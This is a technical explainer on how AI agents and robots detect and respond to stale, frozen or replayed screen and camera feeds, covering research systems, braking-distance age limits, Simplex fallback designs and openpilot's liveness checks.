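NightWatch watches the screen but doesn't make the model reason faster. On 21 of the 49 web tasks, every run failed with and without NightWatch. The agent reasoned for about 9 seconds per step on those tasks, and the pages often changed sooner than that. If every screenshot is out of date before the model finishes, NightWatch can only keep restarting the model or let a stale action through.

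### Why a still screen may not be finished

A program can decide when to take the next screenshot by waiting until the pixels stop changing. But a page can pause while it loads. It might draw its menus and an empty table of orders, wait a second for the server, and then fill in the rows. An agent that takes its screenshot during the pause could conclude that there are no orders. The program can also keep waiting after the page has loaded, because a finished page may contain a clock or an advertisement that never stops moving.

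A screen can look the same when it has paused as when it has finished changing, but a recording distinguishes the two because it shows what happened next. Su and colleagues recorded an agent on 360 practice tasks and labelled a moment as settled if no significant change followed within one second. The watcher learned to predict this label from the frames available at the time. When tested 0.3 seconds after actions that had not visibly changed anything, it recognised 183 of 196 finished screens and woke the agent too early at 1 of 201 other moments.

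A rule that waits for the screen to stop changing needs a longer quiet period to be equally safe. In a single run on the desktop tasks, a pixel-only version of the system spent 180 seconds per task outside the model's reasoning, compared with 113 seconds for NightWatch.

The one-second label can mark a screen as settled while it is still loading. If a slow server leaves a table empty for three seconds, the first two are labeled settled. The watcher can still wait if the screen shows a spinner or the word "Loading", but without either, a table that is still loading looks the same as one with no data.

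### Old observations in context and memory

Most agents give the model a history of earlier screenshots, file contents and search results, called its context, along with the newest screenshot. This history was correct when the agent collected it, but the model may treat it as current.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call an observation stale if it is still in the agent's context but differs from what the agent would get by reading the source again. In their example, an agent reads a shop's settings file, which offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the limit to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers from its context and wrongly says that shipping is not free.

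The Concord system treats each observation as a copy that may need updating, and records which part of which file it came from. When that part changes, Concord finds every affected copy in the context. If the change is small, it corrects the copies in place; otherwise, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the file again.

The test used 40 questions that required the agent to read several documents. The test program altered a fact in a file before the agent read it and restored the original immediately afterwards, so the agent's context contained an error that was no longer in the file. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

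| Treatment of old observations | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them unchanged | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Add an alert that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Require the agent to view the changes | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Repair them with Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Even after an alert (second row), the models answered between 9 and 17 of the 40 questions incorrectly. This matters for any liveness check that ends in a warning. Removing the old data was much more reliable than telling the model about it.

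The perfect scores come from a test in which Concord could detect every change. Its file version detects only edits made through one tool, so if a text editor changed the file, Concord would need a different trigger, such as a notification from the operating system. A web page or remote database may provide no such trigger, so the agent would have to check for changes periodically.

A simpler policy deletes old observations by age. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that answer questions by searching, keeping only the five most recent observations. Accuracy rose by up to 11.7 percentage points, but the strongest models gained little or got worse. The paper uses "stale" to mean old in steps, so the policy mainly removes clutter. It can delete a fact that is still correct and keep a recent one that is no longer true.

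#### A remembered map

Agents can also store facts for much longer, such as in a map of places they have visited. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested what happens when the map is wrong but the agent can see the correct layout. Their agent crossed an 8-by-8 grid with some deadly holes. It had a written memory of every square, and 12 to 16 neighbouring squares were due to change before it set out. At each step it also received a correct description of the whole current grid.

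| Model | Deaths with the old memory | Deaths with a filtered memory | Deaths with no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

The filter prompted the model to compare the memory with the current grid, then removed the entries the model judged out of date. With all four models, the agent died most often when the memory was unfiltered, although unfiltered memory hurt GPT-4o, a model from 2024, far more than the others. The agent died least often with no memory, but memory has little chance to help in this test because the agent can always see the whole grid. A warehouse robot needs its map for the aisles it can't see, where it has no fresh observation to compare with the map.

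The filter's accuracy also depends on whether the agent receives the grid as text or as a picture. Sun and Zhang scored each model on finding the outdated entries, where 1 is perfect. All four scored above 0.88 when the current grid was text. When it was a picture, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but GLM-5.1 fell to 0.067. GLM-5.1 flagged about 5 percent of the "safe" entries as outdated, whether or not the square had become a hole, and its explanations sounded confident in both cases. A designer who wants a model to check old notes against a screenshot should therefore test that step with pictures.

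### Fresh observations that the agent ignores

An agent can ignore a feed that passes every liveness check. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act in simulated households and receive written descriptions of what they see. In one example, the agent reads that a knife is on the table in front of it, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and goes off to search.

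To find where the information was lost, the researchers took 100 such cases and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact at three points. They measured how strongly it favored each answer, after subtracting its preference when it had no history. Before the previous action, the model favored neither answer. After the action, but before it saw the result, it strongly favored the wrong one. The new observation shifted it slightly towards the right answer, but not enough to change its response. When the researchers added a correct description of the situation, the model's answers became correct and it completed more tasks.

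So in these cases the model assumed a result as soon as it acted, and kept assuming it. A computer-use agent could similarly click "Save" and carry on as if the file were saved, even though the new screenshot shows an error. The 100 cases were all failures by design, so they explain the problem but don't show how common it is.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write, before each action, what it expected to see, whether the observation agrees, and what it now believes. The comparison between expectation and observation is a residual expressed in words. In their formulas, though, the model already has the new observation when it writes its expectation, so it could adjust the expectation to match.

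The benefit depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2, a large model prompted to reason before acting, gained between 0.7 and 3.1 percentage points across three sets of tasks. Small models that the researchers trained to use the method usually gained more, up to 31.6 points. All of these tests used text, so they did not measure how often an agent overlooks something in a picture.

A designer can look for this fault by testing the agent's actions as well as its feed. For example, a test program could show the agent the same order list with and without an error message and check whether its next action differs.

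### Perception and decision in parallel

Robots controlled by large models have a similar but shorter delay. A camera may deliver 30 frames a second while the model produces only a few actions. One way to get actions more often is to start work on a new frame before the model has finished with the last one, but each action may then take longer to compute and be based on an older frame.

*Boosting Embodied AI Agents through Perception-Generation Disaggregation and Asynchronous Pipeline Execution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in simulation. The robot model OpenVLA took 153 milliseconds per action when it worked on one frame at a time, and 303 milliseconds with two frames in progress. The warehouse robot would travel 23 centimetres in the shorter time and 45 centimetres in the longer.

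Across six robot models, simple parallel running increased the number of actions per second but cut the success rate by 80 percent on average, and two of the models failed every task. A check that measured only actions per second would have missed these failures.

The Auras system keeps the parallel work, but the part that processes camera frames writes its newest result to shared memory. The part that computes actions reads from that memory at every stage, so an action begun with one frame can take in newer ones before it is complete. This brought success back to 102.7 percent of the one-at-a-time level on average, which is effectively the same. OpenVLA's rate rose from 6 to 17 actions a second.

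Several frames contribute to an action from such a system, so the action no longer has a single capture time. An age limit could use the oldest frame, which is cautious, or the newest, which may overstate how much that frame influenced the result. In either case, the robot should compute the age when it sends the command to the motors, after all the processing.

### Delay and deliberate replay

Nearly all of this evidence concerns delay, where the agent collects genuine screenshots or observations and the world then changes. Xu tested a deliberate attacker, but that attacker altered the real screen after a genuine screenshot was taken. None of these studies tested an agent that was fed old screenshots while the real screen showed something else. Such tests may exist elsewhere, but these results can't replace them.

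These remedies would probably do badly against frozen or replayed input, because their new frames come from the same source as the old ones. If that source is frozen, a check before the click compares two identical images and allows the action. NightWatch's watcher would receive an unchanging image and could report that the screen had settled. A recording of the right page would also pass.

An agent can get some evidence that its screenshots are current by checking whether they show the effects of its actions. If it clicks to open a menu and none appears, the feed may be frozen or replayed, though the click may also have missed. *Tactile* and *UIAnchor* both look for the effects of an action after carrying it out. A recording of the same task could still pass this check if it showed the expected menus at roughly the right times.

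A stronger test would be to make an unpredictable change to the screen. The agent's program could open a small window with a random code, take a screenshot and look for the code, much as the warehouse camera reads a code from a screen on the wall. An attacker who can run programs in the same desktop session, as Xu assumes, may be able to read the code and paste it onto an old screenshot, which is also the main weakness of the warehouse check.

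## What the agent should do when a check fails

When a liveness check fails, the agent has lost its current view of the world but is often still moving. How quickly it has to respond depends on how long it can safely act on the last good frame, which a designer can calculate from the task.

### An age limit from braking distance

Suppose a delivery vehicle drives at 8 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Once it starts braking, it needs this distance to stop:

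*v² / (2a) = 8² / (2 × 5) = 6.4 metres*

Its newest picture shows a clear path of 12 metres from the point of capture. The vehicle can therefore travel 5.6 metres before it must brake, which takes 0.7 seconds. If it needs 0.2 seconds to react, the picture may be at most 0.5 seconds old. For a speed *v*, braking rate *a*, clear distance *d* and reaction time *r*,

*maximum age = d / v − v / (2a) − r*

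| Speed | Braking distance | Maximum age of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10.0 m | 0 s |
| 8 m/s | 6.4 m | 0.5 s |
| 6 m/s | 3.6 m | 1.2 s |
| 4 m/s | 1.6 m | 2.4 s |
| 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 5.6 s |

Halving the speed from 8 to 4 metres per second makes the limit on a picture's age almost five times as long, because the vehicle covers less ground each second and stops sooner. At 10 metres per second no picture is new enough, so the vehicle has to slow down or see farther.

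This formula covers only stationary obstacles, as does the analysis in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, which relates a robot's top speed to the delay in its perception. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) extends that analysis to moving obstacles and adds the time the software takes to decide that it must react. In the example, if a person just beyond the 12 metres walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second until it has stopped, the limit at 8 metres per second falls from 0.5 to 0.14 seconds.

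The limit can also change from moment to moment. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) calculates it for each camera on a self-driving car. For every nearby road user, it searches for the longest processing delay at which the car could still brake in time, and the shortest of these delays becomes the camera's limit. As a safety margin, it uses only 90 percent of the available distance, which would cut the limit in the example to 0.35 seconds. In nine simulated scenarios, the car could stay safe while processing at most 36 percent of the frames it would process at a constant 30 per second.

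An age limit also sets a deadline for the liveness checks. If someone switches the vehicle's feed to a recording, the last true picture ages from that moment. At 8 metres per second, a watermark test that takes 1.7 seconds to detect the switch is too slow, because the vehicle has already travelled 13.6 metres. At 4 metres per second, the same test would usually be fast enough.

### Responses and when they are safe

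| Response | Conditions under which it is safe |
|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The quantity cannot change enough to matter before the next reading |
| Predict forward | The possible error is smaller than the free space, and nothing new can enter the path |
| Switch to another sensor | The second sensor passes its own checks and does not share the cause of the failure |
| Slow down | The feed is late but still updating, and its age is known |
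| Stop | The agent can brake without the feed, the braking path is clear, and it is safe to stand there |
| Hand over to a person | The person has another view of the scene, and the agent stays safe until they take over |

Holding the last value works for the warehouse thermometer, since the air temperature barely changes in a minute. It works badly for a forklift that was moving at 2 metres per second in the last good picture. Predicting that the forklift keeps its speed is better, but the prediction gets worse as time passes. If the forklift can speed up or brake at 2 metres per second squared, the largest errors are:

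| Time since the last good picture | Error if the position is held | Error if the position is predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.21 m | 0.01 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.25 m | 0.25 m |
| 1 s | 3 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 8 m | 4 m |

With half a metre of free space around the forklift, the robot can rely on the prediction for about 0.7 seconds. But the prediction covers only objects that were in the last real frame, so a pallet that has fallen since then will be missing. The program must also keep that frame's capture time, because if it stamps each prediction with the current time, the age check will pass for as long as the program keeps predicting.

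A second sensor may work well but cover less. If the vehicle's camera fails and its distance sensor reaches only 3 metres, a total delay of 0.3 seconds limits the vehicle to about 4.2 metres per second. It must slow to that speed within the space that the last good image showed was clear.

Slowing down helps when pictures keep arriving late. If each one is a second old, the vehicle is within its limit at 6 metres per second. If the feed has frozen, the last picture keeps getting older and the vehicle will eventually exceed the limit at any speed, so slowing down only delays this. If someone is replaying a recording, the agent doesn't know the age of the last true picture, so it can't choose a safe speed from the table.

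Sometimes the agent can remove the cause of the delay. Hsiao and colleagues propose that a car whose cameras fall behind could switch off non-essential work, such as in-car entertainment, or process more frames from the affected camera. Their other option is an emergency backup system.

The agent has to be able to stop without the suspect feed. The simulated robot that stopped near a human arm did so with only its joint sensors. A vehicle can likewise brake in a straight line using its wheel-speed sensors, but to steer round a bend while braking, it needs another source of information about the road's shape.

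Handing over to a person takes longest. DEKRA's *many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* reports required takeover times from 2.8 to about 40 seconds, depending on the driver's task, the type of warning and the definition of a safe takeover. At 8 metres per second, the vehicle travels about 22 metres in 2.8 seconds and 320 metres in 40. DEKRA also notes that most studies examine takeovers with a warning, although most takeovers on real roads seem to happen without one. Handing over to a remote operator does not help if the operator sees only the suspect feed.

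### Why an aircraft can't simply stop

An aeroplane stalls if it slows down too much, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that keeps it flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up, a manoeuvre the designers defined in advance.

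A small drone needs to measure its own motion to hover in one place, and without its camera it may drift into a wall. Motion sensors can briefly replace the camera, as they did when Ingenuity landed without camera images, but their errors build up. The drone also has to land before its battery runs out.

If a machine can't brake, its designer can base the age limit on the time it needs to swerve. At 8 metres per second, a drone with 12 metres of clear space ahead has 1.5 seconds. Moving one metre sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.63 seconds and reacting takes 0.2 seconds, so the picture can be at most about 0.67 seconds old. This assumes the space beside the drone is also clear.

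Stopping can also be dangerous on the ground, for example in a fast motorway lane or on a level crossing. A designer should choose a fallback for each place where the agent operates, and the agent must be able to tell where it is without relying on the failed feed.

### Actions that the agent can't undo

If an agent scrolls to the wrong part of a page, it can scroll back. If it sends a payment, deletes a file or drops a pallet from a shelf, it may be unable to undo the action. For these actions, an age limit is a weak safeguard, because even a recent frame can miss the change that matters. The agent should get a new observation after it has decided to act and before it does so:

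1. The agent proposes an action, such as cancelling order 1041, and lists what must be true first, for example that the order has not shipped.
2. Its program requests a new observation. It accepts only a frame captured after the request.
3. The program checks the conditions against that frame. If any of them fails or can't be checked, it withholds the action.

NightWatch voids actions on a similar principle, though its watcher relies on the same screen as the agent. For an important action, the program should get the new observation from another source where it can. For example, it could read an order's status from the database instead of taking another screenshot.

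Conditions can still change between the agent's last check and its action. Software can often close this gap by sending the condition with the request, as in "cancel order 1041 if its record is still version 17". The database compares the version and cancels the order in a single step, so the record can't change in between. A robot can't combine checking the floor and dropping a pallet into one step, but it can keep watching the floor below until it lets go.

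Withholding an irreversible action usually does little harm, since the agent can look again and retry. But with some actions, such as releasing a fire-suppression gas, waiting for a perfect observation could do more harm than acting on an imperfect one. The designer has to decide in advance how the agent should handle these actions.

### The Simplex design

A fallback is only useful if it works when the main system doesn't. The Simplex design pairs a powerful, complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple safety controller that engineers can test thoroughly. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to the safety controller before the complex one can cause harm.

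The decision module must switch to the safety controller while that controller can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller can start from it and keep the system in recoverable states from then on. The decision module also needs a margin because the state changes between decisions. A common method is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step.

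At 8 metres per second, the delivery vehicle is in a recoverable state if it has at least 8 metres of clear path left, 1.6 for the reaction and 6.4 for braking. If the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle travels up to 0.8 metres between decisions, so the module has to switch when less than 8.8 metres remain. Starting from 12 metres, the vehicle reaches that point after 0.4 seconds. The time between decisions therefore reduces the age limit from 0.5 to 0.4 seconds.

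The switch has to be as trustworthy as the safety controller. *Certified Control* (2021) includes the arbiter, which can veto the main controller, in the small trusted base on which safety depends.

Simplex doesn't by itself protect against a false feed. In the version that *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes for drones, both controllers receive all the necessary sensor data. If that data is a recording, the safety controller will compute a response that is safe for the recorded situation, not the current one, and the decision module may not switch. A failed liveness check can trigger the switch. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a similar trigger. Its decision module switches when a monitor reports too much uncertainty, as well as when the system nears the edge of its safe states. This lets the design handle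 some physical failures in addition to software ones.

The safety controller also needs something to act on after the switch. In a variant by Mehmood et al. (2021), the decision module checks a sequence of backup commands in advance and stores it. If a later proposal from the main controller fails the check, the module carries out the stored sequence. A robot could apply this to its camera by storing a braking plan with every good frame, so that it has one ready when the next frame fails. The plan would depend on the brakes and floor behaving as expected, since nothing corrects it along the way.

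Simplex can also switch to its safe controller too readily. One variant, Neural Simplex, passed limited information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. The later *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the design to perception instead of control and lets the simple and complex parts cooperate.

### How openpilot responds to a failed check

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, while the driver has to keep watching the road. Its programs exchange messages, and each program checks the messages it receives. The code in *Source code for cereal.messaging*, from an older build of openpilot's documentation, combines three tests:

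- A stream is alive if its last message arrived less than ten normal intervals ago. For a stream with 20 messages a second, that is half a second.
- A message is valid if the program that sent it marked it as valid.
- A stream is on rate if its average frequency is within set bounds. For the stream that sets the receiving program's pace, these are 80 and 120 percent of the expected rate.

The rate test uses two averages, one over about ten seconds of messages and one over the most recent tenth of those messages. It passes if either average is within bounds, which a comment in the code describes as "slow to fall, quick to recover". If a stream drops from 20 messages a second to 10 after a long normal period, the test fails only after about five seconds, when the long average leaves its bounds. Once the stream returns to full speed, the short average comes back within bounds and the test passes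 again in about 0.75 seconds.

All three tests would pass a frozen picture that keeps arriving in new messages. They would also pass a constant delay, because the first test measures time from when a message arrives. The receiving code stores the time when the sender created each message, but none of the tests uses it. The code avoids the overfull buffer by keeping only the newest message from each stream.

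A failed camera check causes a soft disable, in which openpilot shows "TAKE CONTROL IMMEDIATELY", sounds a warning, and disengages after three seconds unless the problem clears. More serious faults, such as losing the connection to the car's own computers, cause an immediate disable. A no-entry event prevents the driver from engaging openpilot while a problem lasts. Qodo's *Testing State Machine Transitions in openpilot Self-Driving System* reproduces the tests that developers run on these rules. One test confirms that a soft disable leads to the disabled state when its timer runs out, and another confirms that a no-entry event keeps the system off even if the driver tries to engage it.

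A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 105 metres during the half second before the first test fails and the three-second warning that follows, so openpilot depends on an attentive driver. Three seconds is close to the shortest takeover time DEKRA reports, although those figures come from more highly automated driving, in which the driver may be doing something else. comma.ai's *Safety* requires that the driver can always retake control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button. It also limits how sharply openpilot can steer, so that the car takes at least 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A warehouse robot could use the same tests, but it would need a different response because it has no driver to take over.

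### False alarms and repeated failures

A check that runs once a second with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 fails about nine times a day on a perfectly good feed:

*86,400 checks a day / 10,000 ≈ 8.6*

In a warehouse with fifty robots, that makes 432 false stops a day, or about one every three minutes. If each robot's feed really fails once a month, only about one alarm in 260 is real, and the staff will soon learn to restart the robot without investigating. Running five different checks with the same false-alarm rate would cause about five times as many false alarms.

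Developers may also disable a check that goes off too often. openpilot once tried to detect when its camera unit had fallen off the windscreen. The detector went off 50 times in about 40,000 hours of engaged driving. Most alarms were false, so the developers switched the detector off until they could improve it.

The usual remedy is to respond only after several failures in a row. If failures are independent, requiring two in a row reduces false alarms from nine a day to about one every three years. But false alarms tend to come in groups, as with the on-screen codes. If a failed check has a 20 percent chance of being followed by another, the robot still has more than one false alarm a day.

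Waiting for a second failure also takes time. With one check a second, the delivery vehicle travels another 8 metres, which is too far. With ten checks a second, the delay is only 0.1 seconds, and if failures were independent, there would be a false alarm about once every four months. Checks that close together are less likely to be independent, so the designer should measure the actual false alarm rate on long recordings of normal operation.

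If the agent waits for repeated failures before acting, that wait must never extend the age limit, because the last good frame keeps ageing in the meantime. Some failures need no confirmation. For example, a correctly received frame with the wrong nonce is very unlikely to be an accident, so the agent should act on the first one.

The agent can respond more strongly as evidence of a bad feed builds up. After one failed check, the warehouse robot could discard the frame and stop accelerating. After a second failed check, it could slow down, and it would brake as soon as the age of its last good frame reached the limit. Most false alarms would then delay the robot by a fraction of a second instead of causing a full stop.

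### When to trust the feed again

One good frame is weak evidence that a fault has gone. A loose cable can work for a second and fail again, and a robot that restarts each time will keep starting and stopping. A designer can require, for example, 30 good frames in a row before the robot moves, and double that number each time the fault returns within an hour.

openpilot's rate test does the reverse, since it is slow to fail and quick to pass again. That makes sense for a supervised car, where a momentary slowdown shouldn't startle the driver and the "alive" test catches a complete loss much sooner. For a robot with no supervisor, it is usually safer to lose trust quickly and regain it slowly.

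The evidence the robot needs before it trusts the feed again depends on why the check failed. If the feed was late, a run of frames within the age limit may be enough. That isn't enough after a suspected replay, because the recording would have passed that test all along. The robot then needs a new check that a recording can't pass, such as looking for a random code on a screen in view. Even then, an attacker can restore the live feed when the alarm sounds and start the recording again later, so someone should find out how the recording got in before the robot returns to work.

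The agent should also delete or recheck everything that depends on input received since it last had good evidence that the feed was live. If the picture froze at 10:02 and the check failed at 10:03, a robot may have marked an aisle as empty in its map during that minute. A software agent may have written a wrong order status into its notes. The agent should then compute a new plan instead of resuming the old one.

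### Attackers who want the agent to stop

If a robot stops whenever a check fails, an attacker can stop it by shining a torch into the camera, covering the code on the wall or flooding the network, all of which take less skill than a convincing replay. The attacker may only want to halt the warehouse. Repeated false stops could also lead staff to turn the check off, which would make a replay easier.

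It is better to make each failure less disruptive than to ignore failures after the first few, because an attacker could cause those few on purpose. For example, a robot with an independent distance sensor can move out of the aisle at walking pace and wait where it doesn't block other robots. The fallback sensor must be at least as hard to deceive as the camera, or an attacker will disable the camera to force a switch to the fallback.

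The program should also record where and when checks fail, because the pattern can help identify the cause. Glare tends to return at the same time of day, and a bad cable affects only one robot. If several robots fail at one spot within an hour, someone should inspect it. These measures reduce the disruption but don't remove it. An attacker who can block every sensor can still stop the robot, and a designer normally has to accept that to ensure the robot never drives without reliable sensor data.

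### Fixed code or the model as the decider

When a check fails on an agent that runs a large model, fixed code can withhold the frame or block the action. The designer can instead have the code pass the frame to the model with a warning and let the model decide what to do.

A model can take the task into account when deciding how to respond to a failed check, whereas a simple rule that withholds every old frame would also stop work for which an old picture is good enough, such as counting pallets. A model might also recognise a harmless cause, such as a planned camera restart. Fixed code is cruder, but engineers can test every branch of it, and it responds within milliseconds. A model that takes several seconds to answer can't enforce an age limit of half a second.

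The evidence favours code. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models fetch information again when they should. They wrote conversations in which an agent had already fetched information, such as a share price or a published regulation, and a user asked about it after a short or long gap. The agent could answer from the earlier result or call a tool to fetch a new one. At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly preferred one option.

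The score is the average of how often the model looked again when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. Guessing gives 50 percent. The best of 18 models scored just over 55 percent without timestamps, and none scored above 65 percent with a timestamp on every message. Most models called tools more often once they had timestamps, including when people thought it unnecessary. Giving them the elapsed time directly, so they didn't have to subtract, helped little.

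The models had timestamps but rarely used them. Cheng and colleagues searched the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models and found a timestamp mentioned in fewer than 4 percent of cases. The models also checked again more often in longer conversations, so they may have been judging the data's age by the number of messages instead of the timestamps.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples substantially improved o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, but made little difference to most others. Training on part of the data greatly improved small open models of up to 8 billion parameters. So the weakness isn't permanent, and models released since 2025 may do better without special training.

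This test used only text and measured agreement with people's preferences, not whether the models avoided accidents. The models received times but no explicit message that a frame had failed a check. The Concord experiment described earlier is closer to that situation because its models received an alert that a file had changed, but they often still answered incorrectly. Neither experiment tested a model controlling a machine from a suspect camera picture.

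*ChronoState* (2026) explores having the system supply the elapsed time to a language model through a channel separate from the visible prompt. The model doesn't have to find the time among the other text, but it still makes the decision.

A designer can have code set the limits and let the model choose within them. When the warehouse robot's newest frame is too old for steering, the code blocks steering commands and removes the frame from the model's input for that task. It also adds a notice that no current picture is available, because otherwise the model may carry on from the previous picture. The model can still use the old frame, labelled with its capture time, to count pallets, or it can request a new picture or call a person.

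openpilot has a similar division. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes separate safety code in the panda, the device that connects openpilot to the car. A variable called "controls_allowed" determines whether control messages may reach the car, whatever the driving model has computed. For a liveness check, the permission should work in one direction only: the model may ask for a stop when the code allows movement, but it can't order movement when the code has blocked it.
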